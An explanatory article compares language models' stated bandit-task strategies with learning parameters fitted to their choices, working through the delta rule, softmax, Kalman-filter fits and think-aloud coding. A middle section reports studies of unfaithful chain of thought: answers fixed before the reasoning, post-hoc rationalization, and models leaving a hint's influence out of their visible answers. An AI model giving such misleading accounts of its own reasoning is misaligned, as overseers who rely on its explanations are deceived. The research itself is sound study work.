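# Do language models' stated strategies match the learning parameters fitted to their choices?

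## Two records of one decision: what a model says and what it chooses

Researchers now test large language models on repeated decisions. A common test is the bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", and must learn their payoffs by trying them. Psychologists use the same task with people. They fit an equation to the recorded choices to estimate a few numbers, called fitted parameters, such as how quickly a player learns from a reward or how often it repeats a choice. A language model can also describe its strategy in words, which gives researchers further evidence. The stated strategy and the fitted parameters may describe the same algorithm or two different ones.

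Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, quote a Gemini model playing two slot machines for points. The model was probably Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they prompted to think out loud. Machine 1 had returned −8 and then −6 points, an average of −7. Machine 2 had returned −8, 0 and −9, an average of about −5.7. The model calculated both averages, noted that machine 2 was slightly ahead and that the sample was small, and wrote: "Since I've played machine 1 less, I'll try it again".

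That sentence amounts to a strategy of accepting a slightly worse average now to learn more about the machine with fewer plays. Choosing machine 1 fits that strategy, but a much cruder player, one that picks the machine with the best average and errs in a fifth of its choices, would also sometimes choose machine 1. One round isn't enough to distinguish the two players, but over a few hundred rounds their choices form different patterns. The question is whether the model's choices suggest the same algorithm as its written reason.

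### Exploring and exploiting

Zhang and colleagues took their two-armed task from research on human exploration. A player plays 20 games of ten rounds each, with a new pair of machines in every game. Each machine's average payoff is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and its individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 3. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that it was "a real human agent" and should maximise its total reward. Each round's prompt listed the earlier choices and rewards, then ended with an instruction either to think out loud and answer with a number or to give only the number.

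The player sees an arm's payoff only when they choose that arm, so, as Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, finding the best arm requires exploration. A player exploits by playing the arm that looks best so far and explores by playing another arm to learn about it, which means accepting a lower expected payoff in that round.

Players can explore in two ways. In random exploration, the player picks other machines because its choices are noisy, regardless of what it knows about those machines. In directed exploration, the player prefers a machine because its value is uncertain. Gemini's remark that it had played machine 1 less is a claim of directed exploration.

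### Learning rate, inverse temperature and perseveration

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide to fitting such models, build a simple learner from two equations. The learner keeps an estimated value Q for each arm. After a reward r, it updates the arm it has just played by the delta rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Multiplying out gives Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr, so each update multiplies the weight of all earlier rewards by 1 − α. A reward received k updates before the latest one therefore has weight α(1 − α)^k. For α = 0.1 the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and so on, so the estimate reflects many past rewards. For α = 0.9 they are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009,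 0.0009 and so on, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest reward.

Here is what happens to the estimate of an arm that pays 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, starting from Q = 0:

| After reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q with α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Q with α = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Plain average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

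One missed payout barely changes the slow learner's estimate but cuts the fast learner's nearly to zero. The slow learner's estimate is also distorted, because it started at zero and is still only 0.32 after four payouts in five plays.

Neither learner computes an average. To do that, its learning rate would have to fall as 1/n with the nth play of the arm. A learner with a constant rate keeps following recent rewards and does not settle on the average, as the textbook section *13.3 Temporal Differences* also explains. This difference can reverse a choice. In another trace from Zhang and colleagues, a DeepSeek model had received 5 and 12 points from machine 1 and 10 from machine 2. It calculated averages of 8.5 and 10 and chose machine 2. A delta-rule learner that started from zero and received the rewards in that order would value machine 1 at 17α − 5α² and machine 2 at 10α, which puts machine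 1 ahead at every learning rate above zero. Zhang and colleagues, however, fitted a learner whose rate falls with each play of an arm. With their settings, it values the machines at about 8.1 and 9.1, the same order as in the trace. The description "the model learns values from rewards" is therefore too loose to test, because it fits both learners even when they would choose different machines.

The softmax rule turns values into choices:

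P(k) = exp(βQ_k) / Σ_i exp(βQ_i)

P(k) is the probability of choosing arm k, and β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all arms are equally likely, and as β grows the choice settles on the arm with the highest value. With two arms, only the difference between the values counts. In Gemini's game machine 2 led by 1.33 points on the plain averages, and at β = 1 a softmax player in that position picks machine 1 about 21 percent of the time. This is the crude player from before. Its equation contains no term for how seldom it has tried machine 1, so all its exploration is random. (The sampling temperature that a user sets on a language model is a different quantity. When Zhang and colleagues varied it on their basic models, the fitted parameters showed no systematic shift.)

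Perseveration adds a pull towards the arm the player has just chosen, whatever reward it gave. A player with a strong pull stays with that arm after a loss, even when the values alone would favour switching. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a possible case in three models from 2025. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose between two arms with equal odds of reward, and at a sampling temperature of zero they scored between 0.90 and 0.97 on a "stubbornness rate". Long streaks are ambiguous evidence, though, because a learner that only follows its values also stays with an arm that happened to give rewards early. Fuller choice equations separate these causes by including a bonus for repetition, alongside one for uncertainty.

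### Strategies with names

Fitted parameters describe tendencies, whereas a model's explanation often names or paraphrases a complete strategy. The simplest strategy is greedy choice, which means always playing the arm with the best average so far. A greedy player can get stuck on the worse arm after only two rounds. If one arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the player tries each once, then in 16 percent of games only the worse arm gives a reward. Its average then stays above zero, so the player never goes back to the better arm. In the experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) with a plain prompt and five arms often failed in a similar way. In more than 60 percent of runs, it never chose the best arm again after some early point.

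Epsilon-greedy addresses this by picking an arm at random with a small probability ε and playing greedily otherwise. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms played less often, and plays the arm with the highest total, without any randomness. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average payoff, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Arms with few plays have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats the last choice after a win and switches after a loss, without estimating any values.

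The version of UCB that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison would have played machine 2 in that round, although Gemini's stated reason sounds like UCB. In that version, the bonus also grows with the spread of a machine's payouts, and machine 2's payouts varied far more. The average plus bonus comes to about −4.5 for machine 1 and 1.3 for machine 2. Using the true spread for both machines still favors machine 2, because machine 1's extra bonus for one fewer play (about 1 point) is smaller than the gap of 1.33 between the averages. Win-stay-lose-shift, which is unrelated to the stated reason, would have picked machine 1 if the latest loss had come from machine 2. This is possible, since the trace does not give the order of play.

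In other rounds, a model's explanation matches its choice but barely narrows down which strategy it used. A ChatGPT model in the same experiment had won 21 and 24 points on machine 1 and 6 on machine 2. It explained that machine 1 had the higher average, and chose it. Greedy choice, UCB and win-stay-lose-shift would all have led to the same choice.

### Four kinds of statement

A model can comment on its strategy at several points in a game, and the timing limits what the comment can have done.

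A strategy that a model announces in advance ("I will try each machine twice and then stay with the better one") can influence its later choices only if the text is still in the prompt when it chooses. The histories that Zhang and colleagues supplied contained choices and rewards but no plans. The model must also be able to carry out the plan, which is doubtful for any plan that involves chance. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to choose between two letters with prescribed probabilities ranging from 1 to 99 percent. None did so reliably without a random-number tool, even when given a list of their own earlier choices. Because the prompt set the probabilities, the experiment tested whether the models could carry out a strategy, not whether they could devise one. But a model that announced epsilon-greedy could fail in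 the same way, trying to follow it and making choices that fit another rule better.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before a particular choice, is more closely connected to that choice because the model generates each token from the tokens before it. The two averages and the remark about machine 1 were therefore part of the input from which Gemini produced its pick. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe written reasoning as working memory. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, so any longer chain of steps has to pass through the text. In an extreme case from *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers solved a class of algebra problems perfectly with a written chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. The paper also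 stresses that such a chain need not be readable, or faithful in the sense of naming what influenced the answer.

A ten-round game with two machines is far from that extreme. When told to explain nothing, the basic models in Zhang and colleagues' study picked the machine with the higher average in 90 to 91 percent of rounds, compared with 90 to 92 percent when they wrote a trace. They can evidently follow the averages without writing them down, so it is unclear how much the written arithmetic affects their choices when it is there. They may even decide before they write it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some reasoning tasks, a simple classifier can read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the first word of reasoning. A trace can be part of the computation, but whether it was in a given case has to be tested by experiment.

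A reason given after a choice cannot have caused it, because the model has already picked the arm. The reason may still be correct, but the model writes it with the answer in view. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) documents how strongly a visible answer shapes the reasoning a model constructs for it, and instructing the model to suppress the answer made the effect stronger. Later accounts also omit things that the trace contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. When their thinking text acknowledged a hint's influence, the visible answer left it out in 55.4 percent of cases. Anyone who compares a model's explanation with its choices therefore needs to know which of these texts they are using. That can be hard with commercial models, since the providers in Foster's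 study returned summaries of the reasoning instead of the full trace.

The last kind is a self-report, the model's answer when asked to describe or quantify its own strategy over the whole run. Examples are "I explored early and then settled" and "my learning rate was about 0.3". A self-report, too, comes after the choices it describes and cannot have produced them, though it could influence later rounds if it stays in the prompt. It can also be accurate even if the model has no access to the process behind the choices. A model with the list of choices and rewards in its prompt could estimate a learning rate from that list, just as an outside analyst could.

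## What fitted parameters recover, and where they misdescribe the algorithm

To estimate a player's parameters from a list of choices and rewards, an analyst picks an equation that gives every possible choice a probability, then searches for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted values depend on both the player's behaviour and the equation, and the values alone don't show how much is due to each. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow. They also ran it on bandit algorithms they had programmed themselves, so in those cases we can compare the fitted values with the actual rule.

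### From a list of choices to three numbers

The procedure begins by working out what a sensible learner would believe before each round. For each arm it tracks the estimated value Q and the uncertainty S, which is the standard deviation of that estimate. Zhang and colleagues use a Kalman filter for this, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. After a reward r, the filter updates the arm that paid it:

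κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

Q ← Q + κ(r − Q)

S² ← (1 − κ)S²

Here σ² is the variance of an arm's payouts. The middle line is the delta rule again, but its learning rate κ (the Kalman gain) shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. In the two-armed task, Zhang and colleagues start every arm at Q = 0 and S = 10 and set σ² to 10. The gain is then 0.91 for an arm's first payout, 0.48 for its second and 0.32 for its third, while S falls from 10 to 3.0, then 2.2, then 1.8.

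These gains are the same for every player. The procedure therefore doesn't estimate a learning rate at all, and it can't confirm or refute a model's report that its learning rate was about 0.3. It estimates only how the player turns Q and S into choices:

P(k) = exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k]) / Σ_i exp(β[Q_i + φS_i + ρR_i])

R_k is 1 for the arm the player chose in the previous round and 0 for the others. The uncertainty bonus φ is the number of points the player would give up for one more point of S, so a positive φ indicates directed exploration and a negative φ indicates that the player avoids uncertain arms. The repetition bonus ρ is the number of points the player would give up to choose the same arm again.

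In the Gemini game described earlier, a small habit of repeating the last choice can tip the decision toward machine 1, just as a wish to learn more can. The filter estimates machine 1's value at −6.7 with an uncertainty of 2.2, and machine 2's at −5.5 with an uncertainty of 1.8. Without a repetition bonus, φ would have to exceed about 3.1 for machine 1 to be more likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues refitted the data of 45 people who had played this task and found group averages of β = 0.44, φ = 1.08 and ρ = 1.08. A player with those values has a 31 percent chance of picking machine 1 if its last choice was machine 2, and a 53 percent chance if its last choice was machine 1.

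The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the equation gave to the player's choices in every round. Parameter values that give a larger product fit the choices better.

A ten-round game contains little information, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the parameters of all players of one type together. Their hierarchical Bayesian method assumes that β, φ and ρ are each normally distributed across the group, and it estimates each distribution's mean and spread along with the individual values. If a player's choices are uninformative, that player's estimates end up near the group means. The human group consists of different people, but a language model's group consists of repeated runs of the same model, so its means describe a typical run.

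Zhang and colleagues compare equations by estimating how well each one predicts the choices of a player left out of the fit. The score is the average log probability per choice. For people in the two-armed task, it is −0.393 when the equation contains only Q, −0.346 with the uncertainty bonus (φ) added, and −0.335 with the repetition bonus (ρ) as well. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 67, 71 and 72 percent for the person's actual choice, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the gain comes from φ, and ρ adds a little.

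### Parameters that can stand in for one another

Good predictions don't guarantee that the parameters themselves are right. The usual check is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate players with known parameters, fit the simulated choices and see whether the known values come back. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players over 300 rounds of a harder task with four arms whose average payoffs drift from round to round. They drew the parameters from the range they had found in people, and the group means came back almost exactly:

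| | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group mean | 0.168 | 0.879 | 5.45 |
| Recovered group mean | 0.171 | 0.872 | 5.41 |

The simulated players made their choices using the same equation that the procedure then fitted. The check therefore shows that the estimation works when the equation is right and the player resembles a person, but not how it performs when a player uses a different rule.

Even with the right equation, parameters can trade off, meaning that a change in one can make up for a change in another. Learning rate (α) and inverse temperature (β) are an example. If a delta-rule learner starts from zero and gets a reward of 1 from an arm, the arm's value becomes α. The softmax multiplies that value by β, so only the product αβ affects the next choice. A slow learner with reliable choices (α = 0.1, β = 10) and a faster learner with noisier choices (α = 0.2, β = 5) therefore both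 choose that arm over an untried one with a probability of 73 percent. After a second reward the probabilities are 87 and 86 percent, and after a third they are 94 and 92 percent. The two learners' choices diverge slowly, mainly after a run of rewards ends, because the faster learner forgets it sooner. An analyst with few such rounds can't estimate either parameter well.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the learning rule in advance. They prove that, given Q and S, different values of β, φ and ρ can't produce the same probabilities in every round, as long as value, uncertainty and repetition vary independently enough. The proof doesn't cover fits that also estimate α. It also shows only that the parameters can be distinguished in principle, and an experiment may not provide enough choices to do so.

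Repetition and uncertainty trade off for a different reason. The arm a player has just chosen is usually the one it knows best, so a player who repeats choices looks like one who avoids uncertainty. In the four-armed task, people's average φ is 0.16 when the equation has no repetition bonus (ρ) and 0.88 when it has one, although β is 0.168 in both cases. Without ρ, the equation can only account for people's streaks by lowering φ. The first estimate would give little support to a person's statement "I kept trying the machines I was unsure about", and the second would give it a good deal.

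A low learning rate α can also have the same effect as ρ, since the learner stays with a formerly good arm through several losses. The two can be distinguished only in rounds where the values clearly favour another arm.

These problems are worse for players that almost always choose the arm they value more. Suppose that a player's two values differ by 0.5 and it always picks the higher one. The softmax gives that choice a probability of 99.995 percent at β = 20, and even closer to 100 percent at β = 50. Over a hundred such rounds, the two likelihoods differ by less than half a percent, so the data give a lower limit on β but no upper limit. The estimate then depends on the prior or on the maximum the analyst has set for β. The learning rate α is also hard to estimate, because every α that ranks the arms in the same order predicts the same choices. Noisy choices are more informative, because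 the frequency of errors at different value gaps shows how large the player's value differences are.

### Three models that answered with one letter

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026) shows how near-deterministic choices affect parameter fits. The researchers told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y to find gold. They limited each answer to a single token, so the models could not explain their choices. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds under every combination of two reward schemes and four sampling settings. In one scheme, each planet had a 25 percent chance of yielding gold. In the other, the chance was 75 percent for X and 25 percent for Y.

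When the planets were equally good, the models almost always started with X, the option that the prompt named first. At a sampling temperature of zero they then rarely changed planet. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent, and switches after a win were practically absent. The overall shares hide this. At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek chose each planet in half of all rounds, but with a spread of 45 percentage points across runs, because single runs tended to settle on one planet. (People in a comparable experiment also split their choices evenly, with a spread of 18 points.)

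When X was better, the same three models chose it in 95 to 98 percent of rounds at temperature zero. The first-option bias helped them, since it inclined them to start with the better planet. Measuring how much of that success came from learning would require a test with the better planet listed second.

The researchers fitted a delta rule with a softmax and estimated two parameters per run, the learning rate and the inverse temperature. Their equation has no uncertainty bonus, repetition bonus or term for the order of the options. Group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones. The researchers capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly every estimate was 4.99 or above. The clear exception was Gemini at a sampling temperature of 2 with unequal planets, where the estimate was about 0.93. In that condition, Gemini switched after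 half of its losses and a third of its wins, and about 2 percent of its answers were invalid.

The study concludes that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. It treats the estimates at the limit as genuine determinism, undistorted by the boundary. This is doubtful. The reported totals of about 25 rewards per 100 rounds suggest that a win counted as 1, so the estimated value of a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time would stay around 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is zero, a softmax player with an inverse temperature of 5 leaves the first planet in about 22 percent of rounds. Lowering that to 3 percent would require a value gap of 0.7. If wins did count as 1 in the fit, the fitted equation predicts far more switching than DeepSeek and Gemini showed.

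The extra persistence must come from something outside the equation or from a parameter value beyond the allowed limit. A much higher inverse temperature would be enough. A greedy learner that starts with both values at zero may move from X to Y before either has given a reward, but it then stays with the first planet that rewards it. That fits the pattern in the runs, which nearly all begin on X and end up divided between the planets. A repetition bonus combined with noisier choices could also produce long streaks. Under greedy choice, the order of the two values is the same for every learning rate as long as only one planet has given a reward, so those choices can't be used to estimate α. The low learning rates may therefore be due in large part to the limit on inverse temperature. The study lists a repetition term as a possible extension and notes that the estimates at the limit might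 reflect misspecification, meaning that the equation doesn't contain the process that produced the choices.

The choices do establish that these models settled on one planet early and seldom went back to check the other. If a model claimed to keep sampling both planets, its switching rate would disprove the claim without any parameter fitting. A claim such as "I update my estimates slowly" is harder to judge because it concerns the learning rate, which the data determine poorly.

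### When a high learning rate means a long memory

A parameter's name can mislead even when the fit is sound. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay high rewards but lose more in the long run because of occasional large penalties, while the other two pay less but are better overall. Over 80 rounds, all five models chose the better decks more consistently than 120 human participants did.

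Li and colleagues report that all five models had a higher learning rate than people. Anyone who knows the delta rule would take this to mean that the models reacted more strongly to the latest outcome. Their equation works differently:

E_j(t) = A·E_j(t − 1) + δ_j(t)·u(t)

E_j is the expected value of deck j, and u is the subjective value of the latest outcome. δ_j is 1 for the deck the player chose and 0 for the others. Li and colleagues call A the learning rate, but it multiplies the old expectation, so it measures how much the player retains. An outcome from k rounds ago has weight A^k. With A = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, the same pattern of fading as a delta rule with α = 0.1. A high A thus corresponds to a low α, and Li and colleagues accordingly interpret a high A as a stronger reliance on accumulated outcomes.

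If a model says "I mostly follow the latest result", a high α supports the statement and a high A contradicts it. An analyst who read a high A as a "high learning rate" would record agreement where there is a conflict. The label also makes two studies appear to disagree. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* found low learning rates and Li and colleagues found high ones, but both results describe players that forget slowly.

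However, A is not equivalent to 1 − α. The delta rule leaves the value of an unchosen arm unchanged, while Li and colleagues' equation multiplies every deck's total by A in each round and adds the new outcome to the chosen deck's total. If A = 0.9 and the player keeps choosing a deck that yields a subjective value of 1 each time, its total approaches 10. If the player then leaves it for ten rounds, the total drops to 3.5. When outcomes are good, repeated choice itself raises a deck's total, so the total already includes some of what another equation would attribute to perseveration. A safer way to compare such a fit with a stated strategy is to calculate how much weight the fit gives to outcomes one, two or ten rounds back.

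Li and colleagues' models wrote a reason before every choice, as the prompt required, but the researchers fitted only the choices. In later rounds of this task, the history they gave back to the models listed choices, rewards and penalties but not the reasons.

Other evidence points to a short memory. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options for 100 rounds, answering with one letter. After each choice the models saw what both options had paid, so they had little need to explore. Horowitz and Plonsky counted how often the choices matched fixed rules instead of estimating parameters. Across four tasks, 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round, and 51 to 67 percent matched a rule that picks the option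 with the higher average so far. For people, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. After a rare large loss, the models avoided the risky option for one round, and by the next round the effect had mostly disappeared.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results can be true. The best-fitting rule can also change within one model. In a task where one option was never worse than the other, Gemini 1.5 Flash with its full history in each prompt agreed with the averaging rule in 96 percent of choices and with the last-round rule in 75 percent. In a task where exactly one option gave a reward each time, the same setup agreed with the last-round rule in 88 percent of choices and with the averaging rule in 63 percent. A fitted memory length describes a model in a particular task, as would an accurate statement by the model about that length, so neither should be applied to another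 task without a new test.

### Fits to algorithms with a known rule

Researchers can check a fit against the true rule when the choices come from a bandit algorithm, but not when they come from a language model. Zhang's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* reports fits of the equation with β, φ and ρ to choices made by UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. The epsilon-greedy player picked an arm at random with a probability of 10 percent.

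| Player | Task | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Two arms, 10 rounds | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Thompson sampling | Two arms, 10 rounds | 0.22 | −1.84 | 0.80 |
| Epsilon-greedy | Two arms, 10 rounds | 0.15 | −5.63 | 0.93 |
| People | Two arms, 10 rounds | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| UCB | Four drifting arms, 300 rounds | 0.06 | −9.98 | −2.49 |
| Thompson sampling | Four drifting arms, 300 rounds | 0.03 | −13.18 | −4.80 |
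| Epsilon-greedy | Four drifting arms, 300 rounds | 0.04 | −7.77 | 15.93 |
| People | Four drifting arms, 300 rounds | 0.17 | 0.88 | 5.45 |

(For epsilon-greedy with four arms, the appendix also gives a second set of values, with φ at −0.84 and ρ at 6.02. The signs are the same.)

UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty in every round of both tasks. The fitted φ is positive in the two-armed task, as expected, but about −10 in the four-armed task, which would usually indicate a strong aversion to uncertain arms. If an agent ran UCB in the four-armed task and truthfully said so, its statement would conflict with its fitted parameters.

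φ probably turns negative because UCB and the Kalman filter measure uncertainty differently. In the four-armed task, the filter's uncertainty about an arm, S, grows while the player ignores it, because the arm's payoff may have drifted. UCB's bonus has no term for drift and grows only slowly with time. If UCB plays an arm regularly until round 100 and then leaves it alone until round 200, the arm's bonus rises by about 6 percent under Zhang and colleagues' formula. In a standard filter with their settings, S for the same arm rises from about 2 points to about 9. With so small a change in its bonus, UCB has little reason to return to the arm. It therefore keeps passing over the arms with the highest S, which produces a negative φ in the fit.

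The fit misdescribes epsilon-greedy in a different way. Zhang and colleagues also ran this algorithm for 300 rounds in the two-armed task with epsilon set to zero, which makes it purely greedy. It then has no repetition rule, no uncertainty bonus and no randomness. The fit nevertheless gave ρ = 12.5 and φ = 3.25, which would indicate a strong tendency to repeat choices and a clear preference for uncertain arms.

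The opening rounds probably explain both numbers. Zhang and colleagues made every algorithm try each arm once before applying its rule. The player therefore has to switch in round two, whatever the first reward was, and it rarely switches afterwards. With φ = 3.25, the untried arm gets a bonus of about 23 points in round two, enough to outweigh a repetition bonus of 12.5. After that, the difference in uncertainty is worth at most about 10 points, less than the repetition bonus. Together, the two parameters mimic a forced first try followed by greedy choice, in which the player repeats an arm only because it still has the best average.

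### Can the parameters describe behaviour without describing the rule?

Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that their equation may be misspecified for algorithms and language models, and they present the fit as a projection that finds the values of β, φ and ρ whose behaviour comes closest to the recorded choices. These values summarise what the player did, whether or not it calculated an uncertainty bonus or had a habit. The fit is useful in the way that a map projection is useful despite distorting areas or angles.

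The reply is reasonable within limits, and it can be tested. If the parameters summarize an algorithm well, changing one feature of the algorithm should move the matching parameter in the expected direction. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two algorithms in the two-armed task over 300 rounds.

The fitted β tracks random exploration well. It fell steadily from 0.111 to 0.012 as epsilon rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could use β to correctly rank the players by how random they were.

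The uncertainty bonus, φ, did much worse in the same runs. Epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty at every setting, yet φ rose from −4.5 at epsilon 0.1 to 27.1 at epsilon 0.9. The player that chose at random nine times out of ten therefore received by far the highest score for directed exploration. This is partly because β multiplies everything in the bracket, so the choices determine the product βφ, and φ is that product divided by a very small β. The product itself was less extreme but still changed sign, from −0.50 to 0.33.

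For UCB, Zhang and colleagues varied the constant c that controls the size of the bonus. Raising c from 1 to 8 makes the bonus 2.8 times as large:

| c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| φ | 1.78 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| ρ | 4.78 | 4.68 | 4.68 | 6.16 |

They point out that φ stays positive throughout and that β falls steadily. But φ should have risen, and instead it ended at about half its starting value. The falling β makes the extra exploration look random, although this algorithm makes no random choices. If an agent correctly said that it had started to explore uncertain arms more deliberately, by raising c, the fit would suggest that its choices had become noisier and less driven by uncertainty.

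A fitted model can predict choices accurately and still be misread in this way, as the held-out scores for UCB in Zhang's appendix show. In the two-armed task, where φ has the right sign, the typical probability of UCB's actual choices is 89 percent with or without the uncertainty bonus. In the four-armed task, where φ has the wrong sign, adding the bonus raises that probability from 42 to 83 percent, because UCB does avoid arms to which the filter assigns high uncertainty. The estimate of −10 therefore describes UCB's behaviour correctly, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm contains a bonus for uncertainty.

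The defence therefore works for using β to compare how random players are, at least for algorithms like epsilon-greedy, and for using all three parameters to predict choices in the same task. But the sign of φ and the size of ρ are weak evidence about the rule behind the choices. Zhang and colleagues' fits give language models negative values of φ in the four-armed task as well, and on this evidence a negative value doesn't rule out an explicit preference for arms with few plays. An agent that claimed to run UCB there should get a φ of about −10, so a clearly positive value would be a reason to doubt the claim.

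## Turning a stated strategy into a prediction about choices

A fitted equation gives every choice a probability, so the choices can be evidence against it. Most descriptions of strategy are too vague to test this way. *TextBandit* (2025), a bandit test of four small open models, describes the models' method as similar to Thompson sampling because they "balance exploration with exploitation". Nearly any series of choices balances the two in some way, so the choices could not prove that label wrong. The paper also reports that the models would exploit an option they had first picked at random, even when it didn't have the best win rate. Greedy choice describes this better, because Thompson sampling would have gone back to the neglected options from time to time. The researchers had removed the models' reasoning and chose the label themselves, but a model could describe itself in the same words.

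A stated strategy can be tested once it implies that some choices are more likely than others, and the analyst has to work out which ones before looking at the model's actual choices. The analyst can do this in four ways: by classifying the reason given in each trace, extracting the numbers computed in it, writing the strategy as a program, or asking the model for a parameter value.

### What psychologists learned from people thinking aloud

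Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever goes through their minds while they work on a task. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that researchers should treat these reports like response times or eye movements, as data to be explained rather than direct observations of thought. To explain them, researchers need a theory of how people produce them.

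In their own theory, people can report only what passes through short-term memory. People who think aloud say what they are attending to at the time, which may slow them down but doesn't change the course of their thinking. Asking people for reasons is different, because they then have to produce information they would not otherwise have attended to. Steps that have become automatic bypass short-term memory, so nobody can report them.

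Ericsson and Simon also ranked questions by the strength of the evidence their answers provide. If a researcher wants to know whether someone used a subgoal X, a "yes" to "Did you use X?" is the weakest evidence, since a person could say it without remembering anything. Naming X in answer to "Did you use any subgoals?" is better, and mentioning X unprompted while working is best. Gemini's remark that it had played machine 1 less is evidence of this strongest kind, because Zhang and colleagues' prompt only invited it to think out loud. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" carry another risk, because people may answer from their knowledge of how the task should be done. A language model trained on textbooks knows a lot about how bandit tasks should be done, so the words "upper confidence bound" in its answer may come from the textbooks rather than from how it played.

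The advice to treat reports as data also applies to language models, but the theory of short-term memory doesn't. A model's trace becomes part of the input for its next token, so writing the trace may well change the choice. Researchers check for such an effect even in people. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared think-aloud reports with a computer record of the information people looked up. Thinking aloud took extra time but did not change the amount or pattern of information they gathered, or the accuracy of their judgments.

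### Coding the reason in a trace

In the first method, a coder reads each trace and labels it with a reason from a fixed list, such as "higher value", "less known" or "habit". The label counts show how often the model gives each reason. If a model often gives "less known" as its reason, its fitted uncertainty bonus (φ) should be positive, at least in a task where the fit recovers the sign of φ.

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to code transcripts of people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The models turned each transcript into a graph, with the available numbers as nodes and the arithmetic operations as links. A program then checked each graph for errors such as wrong sums and returned faulty ones for correction, up to five times. Two of the researchers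 also coded 50 transcripts themselves. They agreed with each other more closely than any of the seven language models agreed with them, though the best models came close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable trials in less than two hours for $74, while the researchers estimated that coding them by hand would take 816 hours.

The study also had a silent control group, which solved 53 percent of the problems. People who thought aloud solved 49 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer per problem.

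The amount of text a coder labels at a time affects the prediction. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence of a trace as one step of reasoning. Gemini's trace has five sentences. Two compute averages, one says that machine 2 is slightly ahead but the sample is small, one says that machine 2's payouts vary more, and only the last gives the reason for the choice. A coder who labelled every sentence and took the most common label would record "higher value" and predict machine 2. To predict choices, the coder should label the reason given for the decision.

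Researchers can also derive the categories from the text itself. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about gambles and predict how many people would choose each option. They split its reasoning into separate thoughts, converted each thought into a numerical vector and sorted the vectors into nine clusters. When they replaced the human choices in the training data with those of a rule that maximizes expected value, the reasoning changed to match. The text therefore carried some information about the rule behind the data, although it concerned other players' choices and not the model's own. Such clusters group thoughts by similar wording, so "I've played it less" and "I've played it less, so I'll avoid it" could end up together.

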